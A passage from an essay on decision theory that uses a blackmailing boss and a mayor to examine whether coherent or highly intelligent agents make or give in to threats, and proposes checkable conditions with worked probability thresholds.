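A coherent agent can also want nothing except another agent's loss. As *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* explains, coherence doesn't determine what an agent values. If the mayor's preferences satisfy the four axioms, so do those of an enemy whose utility is the negative of the mayor's. This enemy would rather toss a coin to give the mayor a utility of either −100 or 0, an average of −50, than give the mayor −10 for certain. It will never give up resources in a series of trades that leaves it where it started, and it will pursue the mayor's loss more efficiently than an incoherent enemy would.

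The original definition of a threat depends more on the victim's coherence than on the threatener's. A mayor with circular preferences has no utility function for anyone to minimise. But the boss can still pick an outcome because the mayor likes it less than some alternative. The preference-reversal test requires only that comparison, so it still works for victims with ordinary human inconsistencies.

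Intelligence also doesn't rule out making threats. A boss gains 20 from every mayor who pays, and a more intelligent boss will be better at finding mayors who will pay. Intelligence makes threats pointless only if the targets refuse and the boss has no other reason to carry them out. Suppose the boss enjoys revenge and values ruining a refuser at 5. Publishing after a refusal is then worth −1 + 5 = 4, so the boss gains from blackmail whatever the mayor's policy is. This boss is coherent, predicts the mayor perfectly and does not need hypnosis.

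### When "sufficiently" becomes circular

If a brilliant mathematician became mayor and paid the boss, a defender of the original claim might say that the mathematician wasn't *sufficiently* intelligent, since a sufficiently intelligent mayor would have refused. If the boss blackmailed a mayor who was certain to refuse, the defender could say the same about the boss. "Sufficiently intelligent" would then mean "intelligent enough to do what the theory predicts", and nothing the mayor or the boss did could count against the claim.

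"Coherent" can be circular in the same way. In the debate about EJT's essay, a commenter asked what it would mean for an agent to be incoherent without losing anything. The commenter noted that the discussion would be circular if "incoherent" meant only "not maximising expected utility".

It is clearer to define a sufficiently intelligent agent as one that accepts logical decision theory. The claim is then that agents who follow the theory will do what it recommends, which is true but doesn't show that intelligent agents follow it. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni argues that people who use this approach make a substantive claim when they say it is sensible to regard oneself as an algorithm rather than as one instance of it. A causal decision theorist could fully understand the idea and still disagree.

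To avoid the circle, we need conditions that someone can check without knowing whether the mayor refused. Arbital offers a model for this, because it measures an agent's coherence by whether people can predict its mistakes in advance. For the mayor's game, three conditions are enough:

1. The mayor has coherent preferences and knows the payoffs.
2. The mayor works out which whole policy has the highest expected utility, taking account of how it affects other people's predictions, and then carries it out.
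3. The boss predicts the mayor's policy with a stated accuracy, and blackmails the mayor only if that has a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

The boss's predictions must be very accurate to prevent blackmail. Suppose half of all mayors would pay, and the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time for both kinds of mayor. When the boss predicts a refusal, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the mayor would pay. Blackmail is worthwhile if that chance is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, so the boss blackmails the mayor anyway. A predicted refusal deters the boss only if the accuracy is above 20/21, or about 95.2 per cent.

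Some bosses may also ignore their predictions and blackmail everyone. Let *q* be the share of bosses who do this, and *r* the accuracy of the other bosses' predictions. On average, a mayor who always refuses loses 100 × [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)], and one who always pays loses 10 × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*]. If *r* is 96 per cent, refusing is better only when *q* is below 5.9 per cent. This limit rises to 9 per cent if *r* is 99 per cent, and to 10 per cent if prediction is perfect.

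This version of the claim can be wrong. We could test the condition about policies on problems without blackmail, for instance by checking whether the mayor takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. We could also test the boss's accuracy on past mayors. The conditions don't assume the answer either. In a city where one boss in five blackmails everyone, the best policy would be to pay, and the same mayor would pay without being any less intelligent.
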